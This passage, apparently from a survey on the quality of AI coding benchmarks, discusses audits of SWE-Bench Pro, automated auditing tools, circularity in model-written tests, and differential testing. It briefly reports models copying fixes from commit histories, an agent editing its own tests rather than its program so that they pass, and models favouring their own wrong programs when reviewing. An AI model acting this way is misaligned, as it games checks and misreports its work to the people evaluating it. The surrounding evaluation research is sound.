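These figures need some care because Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result and its oracle was itself a model. The sample of thirty tasks is also small enough that one badly faulty task can account for many rejections. Still, the result for SWE-Bench Pro fits the findings of others who had no product to sell.

OpenAI's own audit came after mid-June 2026. By then, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index for a different reason. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Meanwhile, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

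OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a three-part process. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real omissions from questions that the project's conventions would answer. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view from the statement, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis.

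| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, with a researcher's decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so any faults in those would add to the total.

The faults fell into four groups. Some tests were too strict about implementation, and some statements left out requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer. Other statements were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the statement specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. Finally, some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers and the agents differed most on this last group, which the engineers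 judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

The human reviewers also tended to find several faults in tasks where the agents had found only one. When the agents assigned a fault to a category, the reviewers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. That is fair agreement, but there is still much room for disagreement about what is wrong with a given task.

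OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time named no replacement. It traces the faults to the source material, which was not written as an exam. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often over a long conversation, and they write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change.

Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit. One reader of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the entire benchmark and estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The reader raised the matter in the benchmark's repository and reported getting no reply.

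### Reading all the parts of an item together

These audits took several engineers per problem, which few benchmark builders can afford. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper tool called BenchGuard. It has a language model look for contradictions between an item's instruction, reference, test script and description of the computing environment, without needing to run the item. The model sees all four parts at once because a reviewer who reads only the instruction, or only the tests, may find nothing wrong.

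Tu and colleagues attribute many of these contradictions to "solution fixation", a term from design research. People who have built one solution start to see its choices as obvious, so they forget to write them down. The solver has never seen the solution and has no way to guess those choices.

A single prompt takes the model through six steps:

1. Work out from the instruction what the solver has to produce.
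2. Trace the reference line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Check whether the test script measures what the instruction requires and accepts every valid form of output.
4. Look for missing or contradictory requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as a missing package or a wrong file path.
6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report.

In step 4, omitting a file's name or column headings from the instruction is not a fault, because a solver can find these by looking, unlike the statistical method or threshold the reference uses. In step 6, the model merges two findings if a single repair would remove both, and splits a finding if part of it could remain after the rest was repaired. Each finding comes with citations to the supporting lines, a severity, a suggested repair and a confidence score, which Tu and colleagues warn against reading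 as a real probability.

BenchGuard was first applied to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. The creators confirmed 12 defects, of which seven were in the instructions, four in the references and one in a test script. One instruction is to analyse a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another is to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a string of characters, but the test script checks for the ordinary name "Foscarnet", so a solver who follows the instruction fails.

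BenchGuard's own audit found the 12 defects, so they cannot show how much BenchGuard misses. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had already reviewed these tasks and revised 17, and the team broke the revisions down into 24 separate faults. In 21 of the 24, the question left out something the answer depended on.

Five models audited the 50 tasks in less than 12 minutes, at a total cost of $14.38. Together they identified 20 of the 24 faults exactly (83.3%) and three more in part. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified only 13 exactly, seven fewer than the five models combined. Requiring at least three of the five to agree would have reduced the exact matches to 11.

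Two qualifications apply. First, a language model decided whether a finding and an expert's revision described the same fault. The team checked all 20 exact matches behind the headline figure by hand and found none wrong, but two other models used as judges found 19 and 17. Second, Phylo, which employs several of the team, also published the revised tasks, although the experts made their revisions without using BenchGuard.

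The faults that BenchGuard finds in this field resemble the duplicates case. One task is to find which genes differ in activity between patients with a disease and a control group. The reference also adjusts for the patients' sex, which changes the answer, but the question doesn't mention this adjustment. In another task, the reference drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, and the question doesn't mention that either. All five models flagged the removal, which the experts had left in place. Tu and colleagues suspect that people who knew the study considered the removal justified. They may be right, but a solver who has only the question will keep the samples.

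The models missed problems too. None of them flagged that the phrase "frequency ratio" in one question could mean more than one thing. Detecting that ambiguity takes some knowledge of how biologists use the phrase, and no contradiction between two files reveals it.

Showing the auditor what solvers wrote also helps. When BenchGuard received programs that an agent had written for ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 recovered 10 of the 12 known defects exactly, up from 7. On BIXBench, where only summaries of the agents' work were available, the results were mixed, and Opus 4.6 fell from 13 exact matches to 8.

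### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent to look for faults in the instruction, the environment and the grading. The agent can open files, search a repository and run commands, whereas BenchGuard puts everything into one prompt.

The tool grades a fault's severity by estimating whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instruction, would produce something the tests accept. A hard but clear task counts as free of faults. A fault is minor if a competent developer could fill the gap with some work, though a few would choose another reasonable reading and fail. It is major if no amount of expertise could make up for it.

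The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, which is below average, and above 40% in medicine and AI safety. On the two benchmarks that OpenAI had audited, the results were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major fault | Minor fault only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 36 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 142 |

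These numbers are low for SWE-bench Verified. The two columns total 57 tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found about 82 faulty ones among just 138. The 21 do include both the pylint and the sympy problem, and the tool flagged them without searching the web or looking up the original pull requests. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two columns total 227, which is between OpenAI's two counts. If only major faults count as "broken", the share is 12%, well below OpenAI's 30%. Much of the disagreement over how many items are bad is therefore about how much guessing a solver should have to do.

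In a second mode, the tool also reads records of agents attempting the task. This mode found more major faults than the first on nearly every benchmark where Wang and colleagues tried both. Some faults, such as an environment that has changed since the builders tested it, are hard to detect without these records.

When the team removed every task that this second mode flagged, average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%. The leading entry's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when only the tasks with major faults were removed. Some mid-table systems moved by up to eight places.

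As with AutoCodeBench's filter, the rise alone doesn't show that the removed tasks were faulty. In this mode the auditor can also see which tasks the agent failed, which could bias it toward flagging them. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and found that the auditor also flagged a good number of tasks the agent had passed. The tool therefore probably doesn't just relabel failures as faults, but the failures may still influence what it flags.

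### Finding suspicious items from scores alone

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a third method from the theory of school examinations, where a question deserves a second look if strong students get it wrong and weak students get it right. This method doesn't require reading the problem statement or the tests.

The method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability. Model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, item $j$ has difficulty $z_j$, and

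$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Under this formula, known as the Rasch model, greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. No two items should therefore be negatively correlated across a large group of models. Truong and colleagues calculate each item's correlation with the others and send the items with the lowest correlations to an expert.

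Experts examined the 50 items flagged as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 were faulty. One item concerns the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that used the question's notation were marked wrong.

None of the nine benchmarks tests programming, and there is reason to expect the method to miss the worst coding items. If every model fails the pylint problem because none of them guesses the name `get_annotation`, the results do not vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The method should do better on items where success depends on having memorised the fix, because memory and skill need not go together. It also assumes that all the items measure a single ability, which is doubtful for code. A sound item about databases could look suspicious simply because it requires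 a different skill from the rest.

The data may also be hard to get, because Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark won't have. Once the results exist, the calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 items, so it is a quick first check for a benchmark that has been in use for a while.

### What false alarms cost, and why people still decide

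All of these tools flag sound items too. In the BIXBench audit, 272 of the five models' 383 findings matched none of the experts' revisions, and Tu and colleagues sorted them by hand:

| Kind of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about the scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
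| Valid clarification that would not affect the score | 44 |
| Strong sign of a real contradiction | 24 |

The last row covers only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. Going through all 272 findings took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, since every finding cites its evidence and most are easy to dismiss. That hour of an expert's time probably costs more than the $14.38 spent on the models, but it turned up five likely faults that the earlier expert review had missed.

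Auto Benchmark Audit seems to raise fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked 56 of its major findings by hand and judged 73% exactly right and 91% at least partly right, so about five were entirely wrong. In the mode that reads agents' attempts, only one of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified was entirely wrong. Auditing that benchmark costs about 42 cents per task, or about $210 for all 500 tasks.

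Ignoring a false alarm takes seconds, but acting on one can remove a hard but fair item, which raises scores without making the benchmark sounder. Fixing real defects can lower scores as well as raise them. The ScienceAgentBench team corrected its tasks after BenchGuard flagged them. Of five published results, four then rose and one fell from 43.1% to 41.2%, which suggests that the old version had given some credit in error.

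In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that a leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see how much of a model's lead depends on disputed items. Publishing the hidden requirements would also help solvers by telling them what the tests expect.

The tools can also suggest repairs, but Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each one, because a repair changes what the item measures. The builder can mention the removal of samples KL3 and WL3 in the question or put them back into the analysis, and the two versions may have different answers. For the drug list, the builder can change the tests to accept SMILES or change the instruction to request names. Both changes remove the contradiction, so a consistency check cannot determine which one to use.

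The builder has the same choice with the small item. Adding "count repeated numbers once" to the statement makes the test on 5, 5, 3 fair, while deleting that test lets both programs pass. The builder first has to decide whether the item should test how a solver handles duplicates.

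## Circularity when one model writes both the question and the answer

Suppose the builder settles the question of duplicates, so that the statement now reads "return the second largest distinct value in a list". For the list 5, 5, 3, the only right answer is 3. A language model writes the rest of the item, overlooks the word "distinct" and produces this:

```python
# reference implementation
def second_largest(xs):
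    return sorted(xs)[-2]

# test
assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 5
```

The reference sorts the list into 3, 5, 5 and returns the second number from the end, which is 5. The assertion checks for 5, so the filter keeps it. This item will fail solvers who follow the statement exactly and pass those who repeat the model's mistake.

When one model writes both the reference solution and the assertion that checks it, the two can agree because they share the same misreading of the problem. The check is then circular, and agreement is only weak evidence that the solution is correct.

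### Four forms

Circularity can enter a benchmark in at least four ways:

| What the model does | Why agreement shows little |
|---|---|
| Writes the reference and proposes the expected values | Both may follow from the same misreading |
| Writes the reference, whose outputs the builder records | The expected values are copies of those outputs |
| Revises code or tests until the tests pass | The model has fitted one to the other |
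| Later takes the benchmark as a solver | The items suit its habits, and their wrong answers may match its own |

One item can have several of these problems at once. AutoCodeBench records the outputs of model-written solutions, CodeBenchGen lets a model revise both code and tests, and both teams then scored models from the family that wrote the items.

### How many wrong answers the filter keeps

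The earlier estimate that 99.7% of kept tests are correct assumed that the reference and the test's writer make their errors independently. Without that assumption, the calculation needs three probabilities:

- $r$ is the chance that the reference is right on an input.
- $p$ is the chance that the proposed answer is right when the reference is right.
- $q$ is the chance that the proposed answer repeats the reference's error when the reference is wrong.

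The filter keeps an assertion in two cases. Either both answers are right, which has probability $rp$, or the reference is wrong and the proposed answer repeats its error, which has probability $(1-r)q$. The share of wrong answers among the kept assertions is therefore

$$\frac{(1-r)q}{rp + (1-r)q}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 inputs with $r = 0.95$ and $p = 0.5$. All the values are illustrative, not measured.

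| Method | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, $q = 0.05$ | 4,750 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Filter, $q = 0.8$ | 4,750 | 400 | 7.8% |
| Recording the reference's outputs | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

With $q = 0.8$, the filter is worse than no check. It removes 100 of the 500 wrong answers but also half of the right ones, so wrong answers make up a larger share of what is left.

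The break-even point is easy to find. Recorded answers are wrong with probability $1-r$, so for $r$ between 0 and 1 the filter beats recording when

$$\frac{(1-r)q}{rp + (1-r)q} < 1-r$$

Both $1-r$ and the denominator are positive, so we can divide both sides by $1-r$ and multiply by the denominator to get $q < rp + (1-r)q$. Subtracting $(1-r)q$ leaves $rq < rp$, so $q < p$. Each step is reversible, so the filter beats recording exactly when $q$ is below $p$, however good the reference is.

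The same result in terms of odds shows how much the filter helps:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{right answers kept}} = \frac{1-r}{r} \times \frac{q}{p}$$

The first factor is the odds that the reference is wrong, here 1 to 19. The filter multiplies these odds by $q/p$, which is 0.1 in the first row of the table and 1.6 in the second.

Suppose a model that has misread a statement misreads it the same way again with probability $s$, and a model that has read it correctly does so again with probability $t$. In either case, the model then correctly computes the expected value implied by its reading with probability $a$. This gives $q = sa$ and $p = ta$, so $q/p = s/t$. Therefore $q$ exceeds $p$, and the filter does harm, only if the model repeats its misreadings more reliably than its correct readings.

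On an ordinary statement, $t$ should be close to 1, so a filter is more likely to gain little than to do harm. It may be lower on statements with an easily missed word, where a good reference's few errors are probably concentrated. A misreading can also make the arithmetic easier, as in the example, where the model no longer has to remove duplicates.

The formula counts assertions, but a single wrong assertion spoils an item. If each item has ten assertions, and each assertion independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 5% of items contain at least one wrong assertion. Errors from a misread problem statement tend to fall in the same few items, so the actual share of spoiled items would be lower.

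### How far the interpreter's independence reaches

One argument for the filter is that the Python interpreter, rather than the model, checks the answer, so the check does not repeat the model's mistakes about what code does. If the model writes `sorted(xs)[-2]` and gives 3 as the expected result for `[5, 5, 3]`, the interpreter returns 5 and the assertion fails.

This is a good reply for a large class of errors. Models often make mistakes when they work through a program step by step, and execution catches those mistakes whichever model made them. The reply is complete for items that show code and ask for its output, because they have no problem statement to misread.

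For other items, the reply doesn't cover the statement, because the interpreter never receives it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce, distinguishes the specification $S$ from the builder's understanding of it, $\hat{S}$. If the two differ, the program and the builder's tests can agree with each other but not with $S$, because both are based on $\hat{S}$. Execution can expose a misreading that affects only the reference or only the assertion, but not one that affects both in the same way.

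*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in finite element analysis, a numerical method for calculating how structures behave under load. In a task about a material that hardens as it deforms, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used that interpretation in both its program and its expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

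Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that even in separate conversations, two agents built on the same model share training data and may share errors. How correlated their errors remain after this separation has to be measured.

### How often a model repeats its own error

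Direct measurements of $p$ and $q$ are scarce, but several experiments come close.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) ran models' solutions on tests that the models had made themselves. When the model supplied random inputs and correct solutions supplied the outputs, accuracy was up to 5% higher than on the benchmark's true tests. When the model wrote both inputs and outputs, accuracy was up to 40% higher. Easy inputs can explain the smaller gap. Much of the larger gap probably comes from expected outputs that repeat the solutions' errors, although the two sets of tests also had different inputs and both figures are maxima.

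On one problem, a model's solution failed completely on the true tests but passed all the tests the model had written itself. But solutions sometimes failed tests written by the same model, so the check has some value even when a model applies it to its own work.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two wrong translations of a programming problem into a formal language have the same meaning. Models made 30 attempts at translating each problem, and an automated solver checked which wrong translations were equivalent. About 25% of pairs of wrong translations were equivalent on HumanEval+, and about 10% on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems.

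These percentages don't measure $q$, which could be lower or higher. A second attempt may be right where the first was wrong, which would lower $q$. But $q$ could also be higher, because equivalent translations must agree on every input, while two different mistakes can easily agree on the one input that an assertion uses.

The closest thing to a comparison of $p$ with $q$ comes from an experiment on whole test suites. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of open-source Python projects and graded every request with hidden tests. Separately, they had four models write test suites from a request's specification alone. They ran each suite on the correct human program and, where the model had produced a wrong program for the same request, on that one too. Their second figure is the share of wrong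 programs that the suites rejected, which the table converts into the share accepted:

| Model | Suites that accept the correct human program | Suites that accept the model's wrong program | Projects behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 87% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% | 20 |

If the first column stands in for $p$ and the second for $q$, the filter would do harm for the first two models, make little difference for Kimi K3 and help for GLM-5.2. The data cannot support much more than that, because the second column rests on very few projects. For Kimi K3, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 58%. The first column probably understates $p$, because a suite can reject a human's program over details where the model's own correct program would match the suite. Still, the results make it hard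 to assume that $q$ is safely below $p$.

Cuadron and Gupta also asked ten models to review finished programs without knowing who had written them. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct programs than correct programs by other models. They seem to favour their own reading of a request, whether it is right or wrong, so a builder gains little by asking a model to audit its own items. The other seven models showed this preference less, mainly because they accepted most wrong programs, whoever had written them.

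Some of these "wrong" programs may be defensible. When a model-based judge reran suspicious cases among the agents' 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. A model that accepts its own program in such a case may just be interpreting an ambiguous request the same way both times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that particular models repeat the same faulty reasoning. In one group of problems, 11 of the 34 solutions it analysed came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. This count is limited evidence, because a weak model contributes more failures to any sample. The paper offers stronger evidence in its observation that solutions failing on different inputs often had the same underlying fault.

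### When the test writer sees the code

A test writer that is shown faulty code can also copy that code's behaviour into its tests, adopting an error it would not have made itself. Several experiments isolate this effect using faults that were either planted or taken from real projects.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models a Java method and an assertion and asked whether the assertion was correct. The code and the assertion could each be correct or faulty, which gave four cases, with up to 1,000 examples per case drawn from 24 projects. The faults were small planted changes. The models were 6 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the same correct assertions when the code was faulty. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of these assertions when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty.

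The models therefore judged assertions partly by what the code did instead of what it was meant to do. They rejected wrong assertions beside faulty code with accuracies of 77% to 97%, but they may do worse on circular items, where the wrong assertion matches the fault in the code. The wrong assertions in this test came from failed attempts at testing the correct code, so most of them probably did not match the planted fault.

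Names also affected accuracy, which fell by up to 15 points when the team replaced descriptive test and variable names with `test0` and `var0`. The four models, all now old, evidently inferred some of the intended behaviour from the names. A benchmark's statement can describe that behaviour more fully.

Newer models behave similarly. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used five models and the problems in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They generated ten programs per problem and kept those that gave wrong outputs without crashing. From these, they dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and chose the one whose fault was hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests under several conditions. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

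In one condition, the model wrote tests in a new conversation, where it saw only the problem description. In another, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own reply. The models' tests detected about 25% of the faults in the new conversation and about 14% in the continued one, and all five models did better in the new one.

Tests the model wrote from both the description and the code detected about 13 percentage points fewer faults than tests it wrote from the description alone, and barely more than tests it wrote from the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests afterwards, produced more tests but did not close the gap.

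Tests written from the description alone detected more faults because their expected values were right more often. Their inputs do not seem to be the cause, since the suites ran similar shares of the code in most conditions and these tests were often less likely than the others to trigger the fault. Even deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP problems led to better tests than full descriptions accompanied by the faulty code.

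These faults were selected to be hard to find, so neither percentage applies to faulty references in general. Hiding the code removes one source of shared error, but even then only 25% of the faults were detected.

### Misguided tests and fault-enforcing tests

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied real bugs instead of planted ones. They had 11 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, write tests for 318 Java methods from either the buggy or the repaired version, then ran every test on both versions. A test is misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and effective if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one.

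| Code shown to the test writer | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to the same letters in a different type of text object. The buggy version returns false because the types differ. A model given that version wrote a test that required the result to be false.

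The models that wrote the most effective tests from repaired code also wrote the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This makes sense if writing a good test involves following the code closely, and it means that a stronger model may not solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then hid the code from the test writer and gave it only a model's description of what the method was meant to do. Misguided tests fell from 3.84% to 2.69%, and effective tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. Showing the description together with the code hardly changed the share of misguided tests. Because the description came from the buggy code, it could still carry the bug, unlike a statement written before the reference solution.

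An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), also found that incorrect code in the prompt made tests less accurate, but the loss was smaller when the model had written that code itself. This seems to suggest that models are less vulnerable to their own mistakes than to other people's. However, the study measured the extra harm from seeing incorrect code, so the loss could also be smaller because a model that already misunderstands a task has less accuracy to lose.

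That study also reported how often the generated tests passed on the incorrect code. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure of misguidance, because buggy and correct code agree on most inputs. In their own data, about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired code.

The experiment on 145 changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, described earlier for what it reveals about discarded tests, gives the rates for complete projects. Charoosaei and colleagues call misguided tests fault-enforcing and effective tests fault-revealing:

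| Project | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

Even without the tests that required the program to raise an error, fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered comparable fault-revealing tests by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one. The rates varied widely between changes, and more than a third of the 145 changes had no fault-enforcing tests.

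The same team followed the fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later changes. Between 83% and 91% of them still enforced their fault at the end, and in Qiskit and pandas the developers' own tests exposed the fault in fewer than 8% of cases. A benchmark changes less than a software project, so ordinary use would not remove such tests either. If a builder repairs a reference, the old tests that start to fail are the ones to examine.

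All these experiments used code known to be faulty. A benchmark's builder does not know which references are faulty, and most are probably correct. Showing the reference to the test writer raises both $p$ and $q$ in the formula, so more tests pass the filter. That increase can be misleading, because as both probabilities approach 1, the tests merely record what the reference does. Hiding the reference leaves fewer usable tests but preserves more of the check.

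### Revising until the tests pass

When a test fails, a model can change either the code or the test. A process that allows both, like CodeBenchGen's, stops when the code passes the test, regardless of which was originally wrong.

Repairing code works when the tests are sound. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports large gains on HumanEval and MBPP when models repair their programs using the benchmarks' own tests. A model that writes its own tests stops at the first program that passes them, so a wrong expected value in a test can lead the repair away from the right answer.

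The danger is greater when an agent can change its tests. In one case from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, an agent revised its tests but not its program. The revised tests passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks. In 11 other cases, the assertions were too loose to detect a meaningful numerical error.

Current agents test their work almost every time, but a passing run is only weak evidence that the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 submissions by ten models released in 2026. The agents had run tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and they accounted for 59% of the failures. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions that did not follow a passing run.

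The comparison is not controlled, because agents may test difficult requests more thoroughly. Some of the passing runs also used tests already in the project, which provide little evidence about whether a new feature works. Still, this evidence suggests that a builder learns very little about whether a model-written reference is correct from seeing it pass the model's own tests.

The same experiment also measured the benefit of an outside signal. After a failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told some agents that verification had failed, but not where. In the main comparison, which allowed one round of repair after each failure, this message raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. The gains from repeating the message shrank quickly, and one round that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds that did not. The agents could often do the work, but they needed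 information from a source that did not share their mistake.

### Items that suit their maker

Even if every kept answer is right, the filter skews the benchmark toward easy problems. It keeps an item only if the generator's reference and assertions agree, which happens more often when the problem is easy. As a hypothetical, suppose half of the proposed items are easy and half are hard, and the reference and assertions agree on 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. Then 75% of the kept items would be easy.

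The surviving items may also favour the generator and related models, because they are problems the generator could solve, phrased in its own style. The advantage is more direct when a shared misreading has produced a wrong answer, because a related model that overlooks "distinct" gets credit for returning 5 while a model that reads the word correctly fails.

Research outside programming has measured both effects. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate questions in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the group's average score, and compared that ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on a human-written one. On average, the ratio was higher on a model's own benchmark by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or roughly 10% and 6% of the group's average score.

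To find out why, Yuan and colleagues separately measured three possible causes: the wording of the questions, their subject matter, and wrong answers in the key. To measure the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human-written questions, used a model's answers as the key, and then tested the same model. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the three causes' total effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because models repeated their own errors and received credit for them. A code benchmark should suffer less from this, since execution removes many wrong answers, though not those that come from misreading the problem statement.

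*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found selection in translation. Three models wrote texts in languages with little training data, either with or without writing a reference translation as well. When a model also had to supply the translation, it wrote texts that were easier for it to translate. On texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, an independent error score for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The other two models improved only slightly. A model that must supply a working reference program may likewise produce mainly problems it can already solve.

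When the models also judged the translations, each one ranked itself first. Their advantage was much smaller when an independent measure scored the translations. The result with the independent measure is the better guide for code, where tests replace the judge.

Few measurements exist for code, and most are reassuring. In CodeBenchGen, however, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was twice as large on tests that GPT-4 had written, which is a warning sign. Chou and colleagues expected AutoCodeBench to give some advantage to the DeepSeek family, whose models had built it, but judged the effect minimal. In their sample, the final check by DeepSeek-R1 raised the scores of two rival models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than it raised DeepSeek-V3's. But comparing later stages would not reveal an advantage already present when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems.

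*DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, used three generators from different companies. It tested whether models did better on items from their own company's generator, controlling for each model's general ability and differences between items, and found only a small effect that was not statistically significant. Model rankings were also similar across the three generators' items, with a correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

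*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which presents a method for generating tests of code security, also reports rebuilding its benchmark with a completely different set of models. The two versions ranked models in much the same order, with correlations of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure. After using models that had helped build neither version to correct for differences in difficulty, the paper found no significant advantage for the models that generated the benchmark.

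Both results come from favourable conditions. People reviewed DevBench's items, and AutoBaxBuilder took its solutions from several models, so neither measured the advantage a model gains when it writes every part of a benchmark alone.

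## Checking with several independent programs

If the reference program and the tests share a misreading of the task, the filter won't catch it, but a second program from another source may not have the same error. The builder can check for such errors by differential testing, which means running both programs on every input and examining the cases where their outputs differ.

### What a disagreement can expose

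Here are the two familiar programs for the original statement, "return the second largest number in a list":

| Input | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | What the builder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 9, 5]` | 5 | 5 | Nothing is obviously wrong |
| `[5, 5, 3]` | 3 | 5 | The statement doesn't settle how to treat duplicates |
| `[5, 5]` | Error | 5 | The input may be invalid, as it holds only one distinct number |
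| `[7]` | Error | Error | Both programs crash, so the input is probably invalid |

Suppose the statement instead asks for the second largest distinct value, as it did in the previous section. The outputs on 5, 5, 3 are still 3 and 5, but `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which returns 5, is now wrong. If it is the item's reference, the comparison has found a faulty reference, which is how EvalPlus's rewritten references exposed the errors in HumanEval. Because the outputs are the same in both cases, somebody has to read the statement to find out which explanation applies.

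An automatic comparison can mishandle the last row. A rule that counts two identical outcomes as agreement would accept a test that requires a crash, so the builder should accept a test only if every program finishes and returns a value.

Comparing two programs does not reveal a mistake that both make. The value of the comparison therefore depends on the chance that the second program repeats the first one's error ($q$ in the previous section).

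### One accepted program, then a panel

Archives of contest problems hold many programs that a platform has accepted. A common shortcut is to record the expected answers from just one of them. In August 2026, Liang and colleagues measured how misleading this shortcut is.

Two small models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, wrote tests from the problem statement and up to three public examples. On 114 external problems, their expected outputs matched those of a panel of three accepted programs only 27.79% of the time for Qwen2.5 and 50.12% for Qwen3.5. Each model could return up to three tests per attempt, and the panel confirmed all of them in only 2.53% of attempts for Qwen2.5 and 5.07% for Qwen3.5.

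The team therefore discarded the outputs the models had written and kept only the inputs. The expected answers came from an accepted program chosen before the models wrote anything. The team then compared several ways of getting more inputs, including applying six mechanical changes to those a model had written, much as EvalPlus does. To measure the benefit, they split real contestants' wrong programs in half, used one half to choose the best three tests, and counted how many programs in the other half those tests rejected.

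The team finalized its choice of tests before running the remaining accepted programs on the same inputs. It then removed, without replacement, every test on which any of these programs crashed, ran out of time or gave a different output. The table shows, in percentage points, how much mutation seemed to increase the share of wrong programs rejected, before and after this audit.

| Problems | Model | Gain with one reference | Gain after the audit | Inflation |
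|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 used in development | Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | -0.02 | 10.60 |
| 142 used in development | Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | -1.47 | 14.85 |
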